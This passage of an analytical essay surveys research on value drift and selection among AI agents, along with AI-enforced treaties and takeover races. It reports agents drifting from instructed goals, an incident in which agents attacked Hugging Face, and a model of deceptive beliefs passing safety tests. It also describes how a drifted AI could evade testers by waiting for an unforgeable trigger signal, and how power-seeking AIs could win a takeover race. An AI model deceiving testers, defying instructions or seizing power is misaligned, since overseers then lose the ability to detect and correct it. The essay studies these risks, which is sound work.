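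*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 people who let AI assistants play games for them. Each person chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. The models had already written 512 strategies for each attitude in each game and turned them into code, so the researchers could run thousands of generations without querying the models again.

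In the public goods game, players could keep one unit or contribute it to a common pot, which doubled and was then split equally. In the shared-risk game, everyone received two units if at least half the group gave up one unit each. In the last game, players harvested a shared resource that grew back unless they took too much. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones.

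After each generation, every user compared results with another user chosen at random, and was somewhat more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user had earned more. There was also a small chance of a random change. The researchers ran this process for 2,000 generations, repeated it 100 times for each game and group size, and averaged the last 100 generations.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
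|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Shared risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

(Welfare is the group's total payoff, from 0 percent for the worst possible result to 100 percent for the best.)

If users had copied one another without regard to earnings, about half would have been Collective on average. So small groups didn't strongly favor the Collective attitude in any game. In two of the three games, the Collective share in small groups was close to the half expected without selection, while in large groups it fell to between 9 and 19 percent of users.

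Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some of them consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn more than everyone else. If half of all users are Collective, a random group of 4 is entirely Collective one time in 16. For a group of 64, the chance is about one in 18 quintillion. But in the public goods game, a larger group also lowers a player's return on their own contribution, from half in a group of 4 to about 3 percent in a group of 64. The experiment changes both the odds of an all-Collective group and this return at once, so it can't show which matters more.

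The decline in large groups persisted when the researchers made users four times as sensitive to differences in earnings, or a quarter as sensitive. At the higher sensitivity, the share of Collective users in groups of 4 fell to 12 percent in the shared resource game, yet welfare rose to 94 percent. Most users had switched to Gemini with the Selfish attitude, and Gemini's selfish strategies worked well together in groups that small. Selection acted on how the strategies behaved, which the label "Selfish" described poorly.

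### A model of harmful beliefs that pass tests

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) studied selection with a mathematical model that contains no language models, so the results do not test any deployed system. Each simulated AI holds a set of beliefs. Every belief has a score on a safety test and a true value, which is positive if the belief does good and negative if it does harm. AIs with higher test scores are copied more, and true value has no direct effect on copying. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm.

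He ran each setting 50 times. When test scores were unrelated to true value, deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25 percent of all beliefs to about 35 percent by the end. Selection had removed beliefs that scored badly and kept harmful ones that scored well. When scores matched true value perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained.

Another version of the model drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When 10 percent of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, about 32 percent were deceptive at the end. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second also includes harmful beliefs from the other clusters.

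Eicher then tried several remedies. Tests that gradually became better at detecting true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but average test scores also fell. Tests that kept changing to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when he used them alone. Combining both remedies with random changes in the AIs' beliefs cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value without lowering test scores. He didn't try the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are needed.

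### When cooperation survived

Cooperation did best when agents could punish specifically those who had misbehaved. A farm in Chassang's economy can refuse to trade with a selfish partner and keep trading with generous ones. A player in a group of 64 doesn't know who is taking advantage of the group, so it can respond only by cooperating less, which also hurts cooperators.

Results from a two-player game fit this explanation. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each of 500 runs per condition, a population of 12 agents played one another, and those with higher payoffs reproduced more until one attitude had taken over. When the three attitudes started out equally common, the cooperative attitude won most often for 10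 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style, and the neutral attitude narrowly led for the other two.

Even when 8 of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggression took over in only 12 to 65 percent of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 67 percent expected from random copying. This advantage for cooperation mostly vanished when each move had a 10 percent chance of flipping by accident. Aggression then took over in 52 to 77 percent of runs. Accidents make retaliation less precise, because an agent may punish an opponent that meant to cooperate.

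Zúñiga Bolívar notes that these results appear to conflict with those for hundreds of agents, and leaves open whether population size or the selection rule explains the difference. Population size can't be the whole explanation, because Willis and colleagues got very different results for the two group sizes while keeping the population at 512 users. The number of agents in each encounter and whether they can identify one another probably matter more.

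Agents' behavior also depends on the rule that decides which of them reproduce. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), simulated agents attacked one another when they competed to survive, but stopped completely when all survived and competed only for mates. In the arithmetic market, adding a fine for mistakes would probably have prevented the collapse in accuracy. Selection doesn't always favor deceit. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated that, in the coin game, program-writing agents told simply to maximize their payoff would displace both the deceptive and the cooperative ones.

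The choice of model can change the result even when the rules stay the same. In the donation game, Vallinder and Hughes kept the richer half of 12 agents in each of ten generations and showed their strategies to the newcomers. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate, while those running on GPT-4o became less trusting. But Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the experiment had no neutral version without selection for comparison, so these changes may reflect how each model writes new strategies rather than which strategies succeeded.

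The most useful finding for a critic of the hinge claim is that selection can spread harmful behavior within a few dozen rounds, even if no agent intends it. The findings also help a defender of the claim, because refusing trade, keeping groups small and charging for mistakes all slowed or prevented the damage. None of the experiments shows that such measures could last for centuries, and Chassang's best constitution was still losing ground after 100 rounds.

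### From prompts in a game to the values of later AI systems

An owner could undo the damage in the arithmetic market by replacing one paragraph of text. Values that a model acquires in training are harder to change, because they are spread across its weights and nobody can read them directly. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about irreversible loss, the kind that matters for the hazard.

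It is also unclear whether anything like a value changed. An agent whose prompt tells it to answer silently gets sums wrong because it is following instructions, and the same model would work carefully again with a different prompt. In the simulation of 512 users, the researchers supplied the selfish attitude themselves, and selection only changed how common it was. Training might give later AI systems goals that persist when the prompt changes, which could make both good and bad values harder to remove.

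Humans also had no role once these simulations began. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpfulness survives because people prefer to repair the AI systems that help them, but none of the experiments let people repair, reward or replace particular agents. The agents could not anticipate selection and agree to resist it, as more capable systems might.

Still, even outside a planned experiment, text can change how AI systems behave. Chassang points to the incident that METR investigated, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. The agents passed on ideas through an improvised message board, though they apparently didn't make full copies of themselves. One later agent accepted an earlier agent's mistaken account of how the evaluation scored them, and then set hundreds of others to work. This resembles the spread of a successful prompt, although nobody has shown that ideas on the board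 spread because they helped agents succeed.

A better experiment would let selection act on training. Researchers could start with several small models trained to hold different values and have them compete for computing time in a closed simulation. The most successful models would produce the data for training the next generation, so their traits could enter its weights. A control version would choose the parent models at random. Some runs would let agents hide their principles, and others would let people inspect agents and reward the helpful ones.

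After many generations, the researchers would test the models on unfamiliar tasks with no competition and no mention of the game. If the selected models treated people worse there than the randomly chosen ones did, selection would have changed more than their tactics in the game. The researchers could then remove the competition and retrain the models toward their original values. The time and effort needed would give a first indication of how reversible the damage is.

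## How values could drift without competition, and whether that can be stopped

Values can also drift without competition, from at least four causes:

- Copying errors: damaged hardware or a faulty transfer alters the data that encode an AI's values.
- Learning: experience changes an AI's habits of thought, and its values change along with them.
- Chance imitation: members of a group copy one another until an arbitrary early choice becomes everyone's view.
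- Reflection: an agent thinks about its values and decides to change them.

Many people would welcome changes in values that come from reflection and want to prevent the rest. That is hard because most methods of preventing drift also make it harder for an agent to change its mind for good reasons.

### Copying errors

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that digital error correction can almost eliminate copying errors. The simplest method is to keep several copies of a file, compare them regularly, and set each bit to the value most copies have.

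Suppose an AI takes up a trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between yearly checks. If the AI keeps three copies and each check resets every bit to its most common value, about three bits a year would come out wrong. With five copies, one bit would come out wrong about every 100,000 years, and with seven, about every 30 billion years. Better codes achieve similar reliability with much less storage. Computers can protect their calculations in the same way, by running each step on several machines and using the most common result.

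These figures apply only if the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a data center destroys every copy inside it, so an AI would need to store copies in many places to last. But this takes few resources, and copying errors are probably the least worrying cause of drift.

### Learning from experience

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. It doesn't prevent a correctly running program from changing itself. An AI that acts in the world has to change itself to learn new facts and find better ways to handle unfamiliar problems.

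If an AI kept its goals in a separate component, such as a formula for scoring outcomes, it could learn without changing them. Human values instead seem to be spread across many intuitions, rules of thumb and habits of thought, and Finnveden and colleagues worry that the values of advanced AI might be too. An AI mediator, for example, might learn from thousands of disputes that people exaggerate their grievances. It might then become a better judge of evidence or come to care less about people who complain, and the same adjustments to its weights could produce both changes.

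Goals also depend on concepts that can change. An AI with the goal of protecting people has to decide whether a copy of an emulated brain is a person. If its makers never considered the question, its original values don't determine whether a given answer is drift.

Today's language models show a limited form of this problem called goal drift, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, news stories and emails pushed the agent toward the other goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score ran from 0, meaning the agent invested as faithfully as it did without pressure, to 1, the largest possible drift.

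When the instructions simply stated the goal, average scores over 20 runs were between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents with the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal. Emphatic instructions to ignore everything except the goal reduced the drift considerably.

In a harder test, agents had to pursue the opposite goal for a while and then return to their original one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases across 240 runs, though in the hardest versions it failed to sell a few shares left over from the temporary phase.

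To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and drift fell sharply for nearly every model. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. Agents therefore seem to drift mainly because they imitate their own past behavior, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

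Newer models resist the same pressure much better but can continue drift that another model began. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 quarters in newer models from four developers. But when these models took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted for 30 quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a longer test that involved a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did so within ten quarters.

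The effect depended heavily on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents ranked patients in a queue, most models recovered completely after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues ran each version of the fund simulation ten times and each version of the emergency room only five. Still, their results suggest that replacing an AI that has drifted with a more reliable one may not undo the drift if the new AI inherits the old one's records.

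Long-term memory gives AI systems more records to inherit. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that biased memories of past conversations led every tested model to choose worse settings for its software tools, and that even a small fraction of biased memories could have nearly the full effect. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that repeatedly summarizes its own notes can gradually change their meaning. For instance, a mild preference might become a strong one after several rounds.

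Some apparent drift is a failure to give an AI the intended values in the first place. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave language models about 1,200 personas based on real answers to the World Values Survey. The personas held some 4,000 conversations about topics such as the retirement age and automation in shops, and kept summaries of what they had discussed. Only 2 to 7 percent drifted over repeated conversations, but more than half failed to express their assigned values from the start. If advanced AI has the same weakness, most of the danger comes from how developers first instill values, which fits the hinge claim.

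As in the selection experiments, these goals and personas were only text, so an owner could remove most of the drift by deleting the agent's history.

### Chance in what groups imitate

A group can also drift when none of its members prefers any outcome. Tanaka (2026) studied this in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, using a game in which language models choose a name for an object. The names were meaningless five-letter strings, and there was no right answer or reward. In each exchange, one agent proposed a name and another added it to its memory of the last ten names it had heard. Groups of 2 to 32 agents, all running on GPT-4o or all on Claude Haiku 4.5, typically came to agree on one name.

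Tanaka explains this with a simple model. An agent may be equally inclined toward three names, but it can mention only one at a time. The listener treats that arbitrary choice as evidence and becomes slightly more likely to repeat it, which gives the next listener more evidence for the same name. If agents could transmit their full uncertainty instead of a single name, a group that started neutral would stay neutral.

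The model predicts how fast this happens. Let N be the number of agents, K the number of names, m the number of names a speaker mentions at once, and α the fraction of the way a listener moves toward what it hears. Tanaka measures agreement by adding up the squares of the names' average shares, which gives 1/K when all names are equally popular and 1 when everyone uses the same one. From a neutral start, each exchange raises agreement on average by

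α²/(mN²) × (1 − 1/K)

If a group doubles, each exchange has a quarter of the effect, so consensus takes about four times as many exchanges in total, or twice as many per agent. The experiments came close to this pattern, although Tanaka ran only five trials for each model and group size.

Large groups are less random, but they amplify small biases. In another experiment, GPT-4o agents chose between the names "Dog" and "Cat." Groups of 8 sometimes settled on one and sometimes on the other, whereas groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat." In the model, the chance that a slightly favored name wins is about

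1/(1 + e^(−mNh/α))

where h measures the bias. Suppose an agent that is evenly split between the names says "Cat" 50.05 percent of the time, which corresponds to an h of 0.002, and listeners move a fifth of the way toward each name they hear. "Cat" then wins about 52 percent of the time in a group of 8 and more than 99.9 percent of the time in a group of 800.

This makes chance a minor worry for a digital population of billions. If everyone could talk to everyone else, coming to agree by chance would take billions of exchanges per agent. A tiny bias shared by all the copies would be much more dangerous, because inspectors who tested one agent at a time might never notice it. Chance would matter more if a few small councils made the important decisions, or if colonies lost contact and drifted separately.

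Names for an object are an easy case, though, because nobody has a reason to oppose any of them. People and AI systems may resist changes to values that matter to them, and Tanaka's model leaves this out.

### Resets, tests and votes

Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to prevent drift even if individual AI systems sometimes change their values. One is to keep an unaltered copy of the original system and consult it. Before a difficult decision, a power could start up a copy with no experience since its creation, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for its judgment. The choice and order of the facts might sway the copy, so the power could brief many copies differently and compare their answers. Some copies could also advise on how to brief the others.

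For routine work, such as answering customers' questions, a power could often return its AI systems to a tested state, as a superorganism would. But an AI doing research needs to build on months or years of work, so less experienced copies would have to supervise it. The copies might not be able to judge every idea, but they could refuse to approve anything that looked dangerous.

AI systems could also test one another in simulated emergencies. Testers as capable as the AI they are testing should notice any clue that would give the test away. But an AI that had drifted could wait to act on its changed values until it saw a signal that its testers can't produce, such as the two prime factors of a very large number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. Supervisors would then need to watch for such signals or read the AI's internal computations.

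Majority votes reduce errors when the errors are independent. If each of three AI systems is wrong 5 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.7 percent of the time. With five systems, that falls to about 0.1 percent.

Majority voting among copies of an AI cannot correct errors that all the copies share. Suppose a misleading briefing fools every copy in 1 percent of cases, and each copy otherwise errs independently 5 percent of the time. Five voters then give the wrong answer about 1.1 percent of the time, and adding voters cannot bring this below 1 percent. If each copy is independently wrong 60 percent of the time on a question, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. It is wrong 65 percent of the time with three voters and about 98 percent of the time with 101.

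Copies of one AI are especially likely to share errors because they have the same training. They should also vote before they talk to one another. Finnveden and colleagues suggest letting copies discuss hard cases, which may bring out considerations that some of them missed, but Tanaka's results show that discussion can lead agents to agree for no good reason.

A reset copy made in 2040 and started in 2540 would have to learn what had changed over five centuries before it could judge a dispute, and that learning could change its values too. A power that feared such a change enough could avoid unfamiliar questions by banning certain kinds of philosophy or even stopping technological progress. Frequent resets might also wrong the AI systems if those systems have experiences that matter morally, a question that Finnveden and colleagues raise but set aside.

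They conclude that an institution could probably eliminate nearly all drift from within if it wanted to, though they can't rule out every source. Some causes of change may also fade without much effort. AI systems don't age or need successors as human rulers do, and once a society has made all the important inventions, new ones can't disrupt its values.

### What stability costs when there are rivals

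That conclusion is less reassuring in a multipolar world. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods to maintain stability, because it could prevent anyone else from running faster and less reliable AI. Rival powers don't have this protection. Each has to decide for itself whether to use such methods, and one that spends too much time or money on them may fall behind.

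Resets are an obvious example because they erase valuable experience. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents need to learn from their work after deployment, which current ones can't do reliably. Suppose that each month of experience raises an AI's output by 10 percent of its starting level, and that power A resets its AI systems every month and power B every year. On average, A's systems produce 5 percent more than new ones, and B's produce 60 percent more. B therefore gets about 50 percent more work than A from the same hardware.

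A could narrow the gap by testing what its AI systems had learned and building the approved lessons into the version it resets to, but that version would then change over time. If testers compare each version only with the one before and overlook any shift smaller than 1 percent, 50 such shifts in the same direction could add up to a large one. To catch this, they would also have to compare each version with the original.

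Finnveden and colleagues expect a world with advanced AI to be rich enough to afford a great deal of stability, but they consider it harder to get powers to agree with one another. Powers A and B would both be safer if they reset their AI systems on the same schedule, but each would gain by secretly letting its own systems run longer.

Having many powers also helps, as Beren argues, because the others can contain one that goes wrong. If each of 20 powers has a 1 percent chance per century of drifting badly, the chance that at least one will drift in a given century is 18 percent, but there is almost no chance that most of them will. Over many centuries, though, most would eventually drift unless the others also restored the original values of those that had. And as with votes, having many powers protects the world only if they drift independently, and powers that all rely on the same model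 could go wrong together.

### When a change counts as decline

Drift adds to the hazard only if the damage is severe and permanent, and some changes might be improvements.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row. The instructions told the agents to favor one value over another, such as speed over security, while comments in the code contained arguments for the opposite. When GPT-5 mini was told to favor speed, it broke its instructions more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. When it was told to favor security and the comments favored speed, it hardly drifted.

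Saebo and colleagues think the agents drifted toward values they had acquired in training. The code's owner would see this as disobedience, while customers whose payments the code protects might be grateful. But the same tendency lets an outsider manipulate an agent by inventing a security problem. Grok Code Fast 1 also drifted away from privacy when comments urged it to.

The damage from random change would depend on how fragile a good future is. Suppose a good future has ten essential features, such as conscious experience and freedom from cruelty, and each has a 2 percent chance per century of permanently disappearing. If losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's value, the chance of that happening is about 18 percent per century. If each is instead worth a tenth of the total and the others keep their value without it, no single loss is a catastrophe and the expected loss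 is only 2 percent per century.

Robin Hanson fears that human culture is already drifting toward decline. In recent essays, he argues that people adopt most of their norms by copying others, without knowing why those norms work. Copying produces useful norms only if many different cultures exist, cultures with bad norms fail, and norms change slowly enough for failure to weed out the bad ones. A few centuries ago, the world had thousands of peasant cultures, and famine, disease and war destroyed many of those that worked badly. Since then, trade and mass media have merged much of the world into one culture, wealth and peace have weakened selection, and norms have changed faster. His main example of the result is that birth rates in most rich countries have fallen too low to maintain their populations.

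In Hanson's argument, competition among cultures prevents decline, whereas in the selection theories described earlier it causes decline. His reasoning could apply even more strongly to a digital population made up of copies of a few models, which would have little variety and might face no serious threat to its survival.

The main objection is that Hanson measures decline by whether a culture survives and grows. People who have fewer children may be living as they want to, and a norm can be good even if it makes a society smaller. Hanson can reply that a culture can't preserve its good norms if it dies out. Critics can also argue that people can study a norm's effects and change it if it is harmful, without waiting for their society to collapse. AI could make this much easier, but the people and AI systems judging the effects would be relying on values that may also have drifted.

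A more hopeful view is that agents who reflect long and carefully will come to hold similar values wherever they start. This would make sense if there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion and good reasoners tend to discover them. Derek Parfit hoped for something like this, and compared the main traditions in ethics to climbers on different sides of the same mountain. Finnveden and colleagues mention another possibility, that agents will give weight to the values of distant strangers because they expect strangers who reason as they do to return the favor. If either idea is right, reflection might undo some of the harm from other kinds of drift.

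The best-known objection is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An AI whose only goal is to make paper clips could understand every moral argument and have no reason to act on any of them. Philosophers still disagree about basic questions after more than two thousand years, although digital minds might spend far longer on them. Even if AI systems did agree, it might be because they were trained similarly or imitated one another.

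Finnveden and colleagues suggest ways to distinguish drift from a reasonable response to new information. A change is suspect if copies of a system reach different conclusions when given the same arguments in a different order. It is also suspect if the original system, given an accurate summary of the later system's views, is confident that they break a rule it never wanted broken.

The check on order wouldn't reveal a bias that all the copies share, and consulting the original could block real progress. A slave owner in 1750 who heard an accurate summary of his descendants' views on slavery might well have concluded that something had corrupted them. If powers give their original AI systems a permanent veto over such changes, the people who design those systems during the AI transition will have far more influence over the future than anyone later. If they instead leave their values open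 to revision, later generations will keep some of that influence, but the risk of decline will remain.

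## What could end the rivalry

A long rivalry is much less dangerous if it has a good chance of ending safely before it causes a catastrophe. One power might come to dominate the rest, rivals might sign treaties that AI systems enforce, or defense might become so much easier than attack that nobody gains by starting a war.

### One power pulls ahead

Forethought, a research group that studies the AI transition, published MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* in 2025. MacAskill expects one country, or a coalition of allies, to become far more powerful than all the others, even if no small group seizes control. He argues that AI that improves AI could make capability grow super-exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

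Under ordinary exponential growth, a short lead stays small. If two powers double their capability every year and one is three months behind, the leader is always 19 percent ahead. Suppose instead that the leader's first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, while the rival follows the same path three months behind. The leader starts 25 percent ahead, is four times as capable as its rival after eleven months, and is 14 times as capable a week before the year ends.

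Physical limits would eventually stop such growth, and the rival would reach them about three months after the leader. A brief lead therefore brings lasting dominance only if the leader uses it before the rival catches up.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this race between two power-seeking AI systems. The leader wins if the time it needs to prepare an attack is shorter than its rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defense. If the lag averages 60 days, the attack 6 and the defense 3, the leader almost certainly wins. If the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defense 3, its chance is about 0.3 percent. (The model works with any unit of time.)

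They suspect attack will often be quicker than defense, at least in cyberwarfare with small budgets. If a system has a hundred weaknesses and each side has time to find only one, the attacker will probably find one that the defender hasn't fixed. With much larger budgets, the defender might find and fix nearly all of them. In another illustration, they assume the lag will probably be months, while attack and defense take days. Under these assumptions, they get at least a 92 percent chance that one system wins.

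That figure depends on the model's assumption that an attack permanently disempowers any rival that hasn't prepared a defense. Against a nuclear state, the attacker would have to disable hidden missiles and submarines before they could launch, and better software might not be enough to do that. Rivals could also shorten the lag by stealing the leader's AI, or sabotage the leader if they saw the attack coming. And a leader with a decisive advantage might decline to use it.

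A dominant power could probably keep its position. *AGI and Lock-in* considers the extreme method of assigning each person a loyal AI that watches them all the time. In 2022, renting about as much computing power as a human brain has, or more, cost roughly $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. If computing gets six times cheaper every decade, the low end of the historical range Finnveden and colleagues give, the price would fall to about $2,400 a year after two decades. They think much less surveillance would be enough, provided the power could stop others from building rival armies or leaving for space. They are less sure about cyberattacks, which might do more damage when control is centralized.

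The main drawback is that everything then depends on the winner's values. MacAskill warns that people who become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. He imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality and filling the government, police and army with copies of it. A future dictator might not even need to spy on citizens, because the regime could design them to approve of it. Nobody could make the dictator listen to opposing views, though some dictators might still choose to reflect or give up power.

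Ending a rivalry this way is therefore safer only if the winner is likely enough to rule well. In the earlier example, the rivalry has a one-in-six chance of eventually ending in catastrophe, so an immediate takeover would reduce the danger only if its own chance of ruining the future, during the fighting or afterward, were below one in six.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many powers to a single winner for a similar reason. If each AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single winner will probably not share them. Among a large number of AIs, about a tenth would, and humans could look for allies in that group. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that persistent war among the AIs could reverse this conclusion, since humans might die as bystanders.

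### Treaties with their own police

Rivals could instead give an AI the job of enforcing an agreement between them. MacAskill describes how this might work for a constitution. The people who write it would train an AI to understand the text, with the goal of enforcing it. They would then make sure that every military and police AI obeys the text, consults the enforcer about unclear cases, and stops anyone from building forces that don't obey it. The same kind of backups and resets that prevent drift would keep the enforcer loyal to the original text.

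Two countries could do the same with a treaty, if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AI systems were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks such verification should be possible in principle once people can reliably read an AI's goals from its weights.

Such a treaty could solve the commitment problem that leads a declining power to attack. In the three-period example, A attacked because B couldn't credibly promise to leave A its share once B was stronger. If B's own army would refuse an order to seize that share, B's promise would be credible and A would have no reason to attack.

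Cheating by building a secret army would be difficult, because it takes many steps and inspectors might notice any of them. If each of ten steps had an 80 percent chance of escaping notice, all ten would escape only about 11 percent of the time. A hidden instruction in the enforcing AI would be more dangerous, since a single act of sabotage could give one side control of an entire army. The parties would therefore have to build the enforcing AI together, or let each side inspect every stage of the other's work.

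The treaty would also have to cover every power that could become a serious threat. If A and B limited their forces and C didn't sign, C might outgrow both. And each state would have to accept that in some circumstances its own army wouldn't obey it, even if its citizens had come to think the treaty unjust.

### An AI with several owners

States could go further and own a powerful AI jointly. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) examined what such an AI should do when its owners have different beliefs as well as different goals. They wanted to make joint ownership attractive enough that countries would choose it over racing to build separate military systems.

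If the owners have the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the AI should give each owner's interests a fixed weight and maximize the weighted total. Every *Pareto-optimal* policy has this form. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one owner better off without making another worse off.

Critch and Russell show that fixed weights fail when beliefs differ. In their example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob before either has seen the cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20, and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it is green.

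If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer the second arrangement, although neither cares about the color, because each expects to get the whole cake.

In the general result, an owner's weight after each new observation is proportional to

starting weight × probability the owner gave to everything observed so far

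The AI also uses each owner's beliefs to judge how well a plan serves that owner. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1, so the AI gives Alice the cake. Control shifts toward whoever predicts better, and each owner accepts this in advance because each trusts their own predictions.

Small differences in predictive skill could shift nearly all the control to the better predictor. If A assigns 60 percent probability to what actually happens each year and B assigns 40 percent, A's weight relative to B's grows by half every year. After ten years, A has 98 percent of the total weight. B may still keep a good share of the resources if losing everything would be terrible for it. In the cake example, if ending up with nothing were worth −200 instead of 0 to each person, the robot would split the cake whatever its color.

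Bets of this kind might even prevent a war that disagreement would otherwise cause. In the earlier example, no fixed division of a prize worth 100 satisfied both sides, because A put its own chance of victory at 80 percent and B put A's chance at 40 percent. Suppose a jointly owned AI could inspect both armies and determine who would win. If the predicted winner got 90 and the other side got 10, A would expect 74, compared with 70 from war, and B would expect 58, compared with 50 from war.

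The loser would also have a reason to accept the result, because it would now expect to lose a war. Bets on other subjects wouldn't give it that reason. If B lost most of its weight by predicting economic growth badly, it might still have the stronger army. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if the parties remain willing to honor them after the bets are settled. Critch and Russell also assume that each party knows exactly what the others believe and still disagrees. They leave for later work the case in which the owners can still interfere with the AI after building it.

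### Who would sign while power is shifting

A rising power can usually get better terms by waiting, while a declining power wants to sign early. In the three-period example, B, the rising power, should accept a treaty because A would otherwise attack at once. But if B thinks A is bluffing, it has a reason to delay until it is stronger, and the delay may cause the war.

Rivals may find it easier to sign an agreement before anyone knows who will win. Suppose two powers are racing for control of everything, which is worth 100 to each, and the loser gets nothing. If each thinks it has a 50 percent chance of winning, an equal division worth 50 is as good as racing, and better for a power that dislikes risk. If both are overconfident and think their chances are 70 percent, each values the race at 70 and refuses an equal division.

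A shared danger can make two rivals willing to compromise. Suppose both believe there is a 30 percent chance that the race will ruin everyone, and each believes that otherwise it has a 70 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100. Each then expects only 0.7 × 0.7 × 100, or 49, from racing, and should accept an even split worth 50. Evidence about the risks of racing could therefore help even if neither side becomes less selfish or less confident of winning.

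Fast change gives leaders another reason to sign an agreement. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that AI could speed up the technological and social changes that cause wars. If change came ten times faster than it does now, a leader with 30 years to live would go through 300 years' worth of it. Even leaders who care little about the distant future might want stronger institutions to help them stay alive and in office.

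Rivals wouldn't have to agree on permanent terms. Two powers could sign a treaty for ten years, learn how well inspection works and then extend it. But Finnveden and colleagues expect coordination among rivals to be a much bigger obstacle than the resources needed for stability. The hardest time to sign is probably the middle of the AI transition, when one side can see it is about to pull ahead. If both sides still exist once growth slows near physical limits, neither will gain much by waiting.

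### When attack doesn't pay

*Defense dominance* is a condition in which holding territory or other assets takes far fewer resources than seizing them. It lets powers survive side by side without trusting each other. For example, if defense takes a tenth of the resources that attack does, a power can hold out against a rival almost ten times as strong.

On Earth, defense has had the advantage only temporarily. MacAskill cites castles and trenches, which worked until attackers found ways to overcome them. He thinks defense could stay ahead permanently if it still has the advantage at *technological maturity*, when people and AI have invented everything important. But nobody knows which side will be ahead then.

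A faster-growing power could overwhelm its rival's defenses before all resources have owners. If A's population and army double every year and B's every two years, A's strength relative to B's grows tenfold in less than seven years, enough to cancel a tenfold defensive advantage. A defensive advantage protects the slower-growing power much better once all resources have owners and neither side can grow much without conquest.

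Nuclear deterrence protects a state through the threat of retaliation, since the state usually can't stop an enemy's missiles. A mistake by either side could still destroy both. With defense dominance, an attack would mostly fail, so mistakes would matter less.

### War across space

Great distances might favor the defender more reliably. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours made this argument in 2026, drawing on an analysis by researcher Beren Millidge, who also wrote *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*. They imagine a war between two civilizations that each control a galaxy and have all the technology known physics allows. The galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda.

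The attacker has three main weapons.

**Lasers** arrive without warning. A 10^35-watt beam would deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, but his own figures give the longer time.) An attacker 2.5 million light-years away sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit stars and planets, which move predictably, but would probably miss a habitat that occasionally changes course at random.

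**Projectiles** moving at close to the speed of light can steer toward moving targets, but the light from their launch arrives first. At 90 percent of light speed, that lead could give the defender more than 250,000 years of warning. The defender only has to push a projectile slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it.

Invasion fleets have to carry fuel or equipment to slow down, and braking makes them visible for thousands of years. When they arrive, they face a defender with all its industry nearby.

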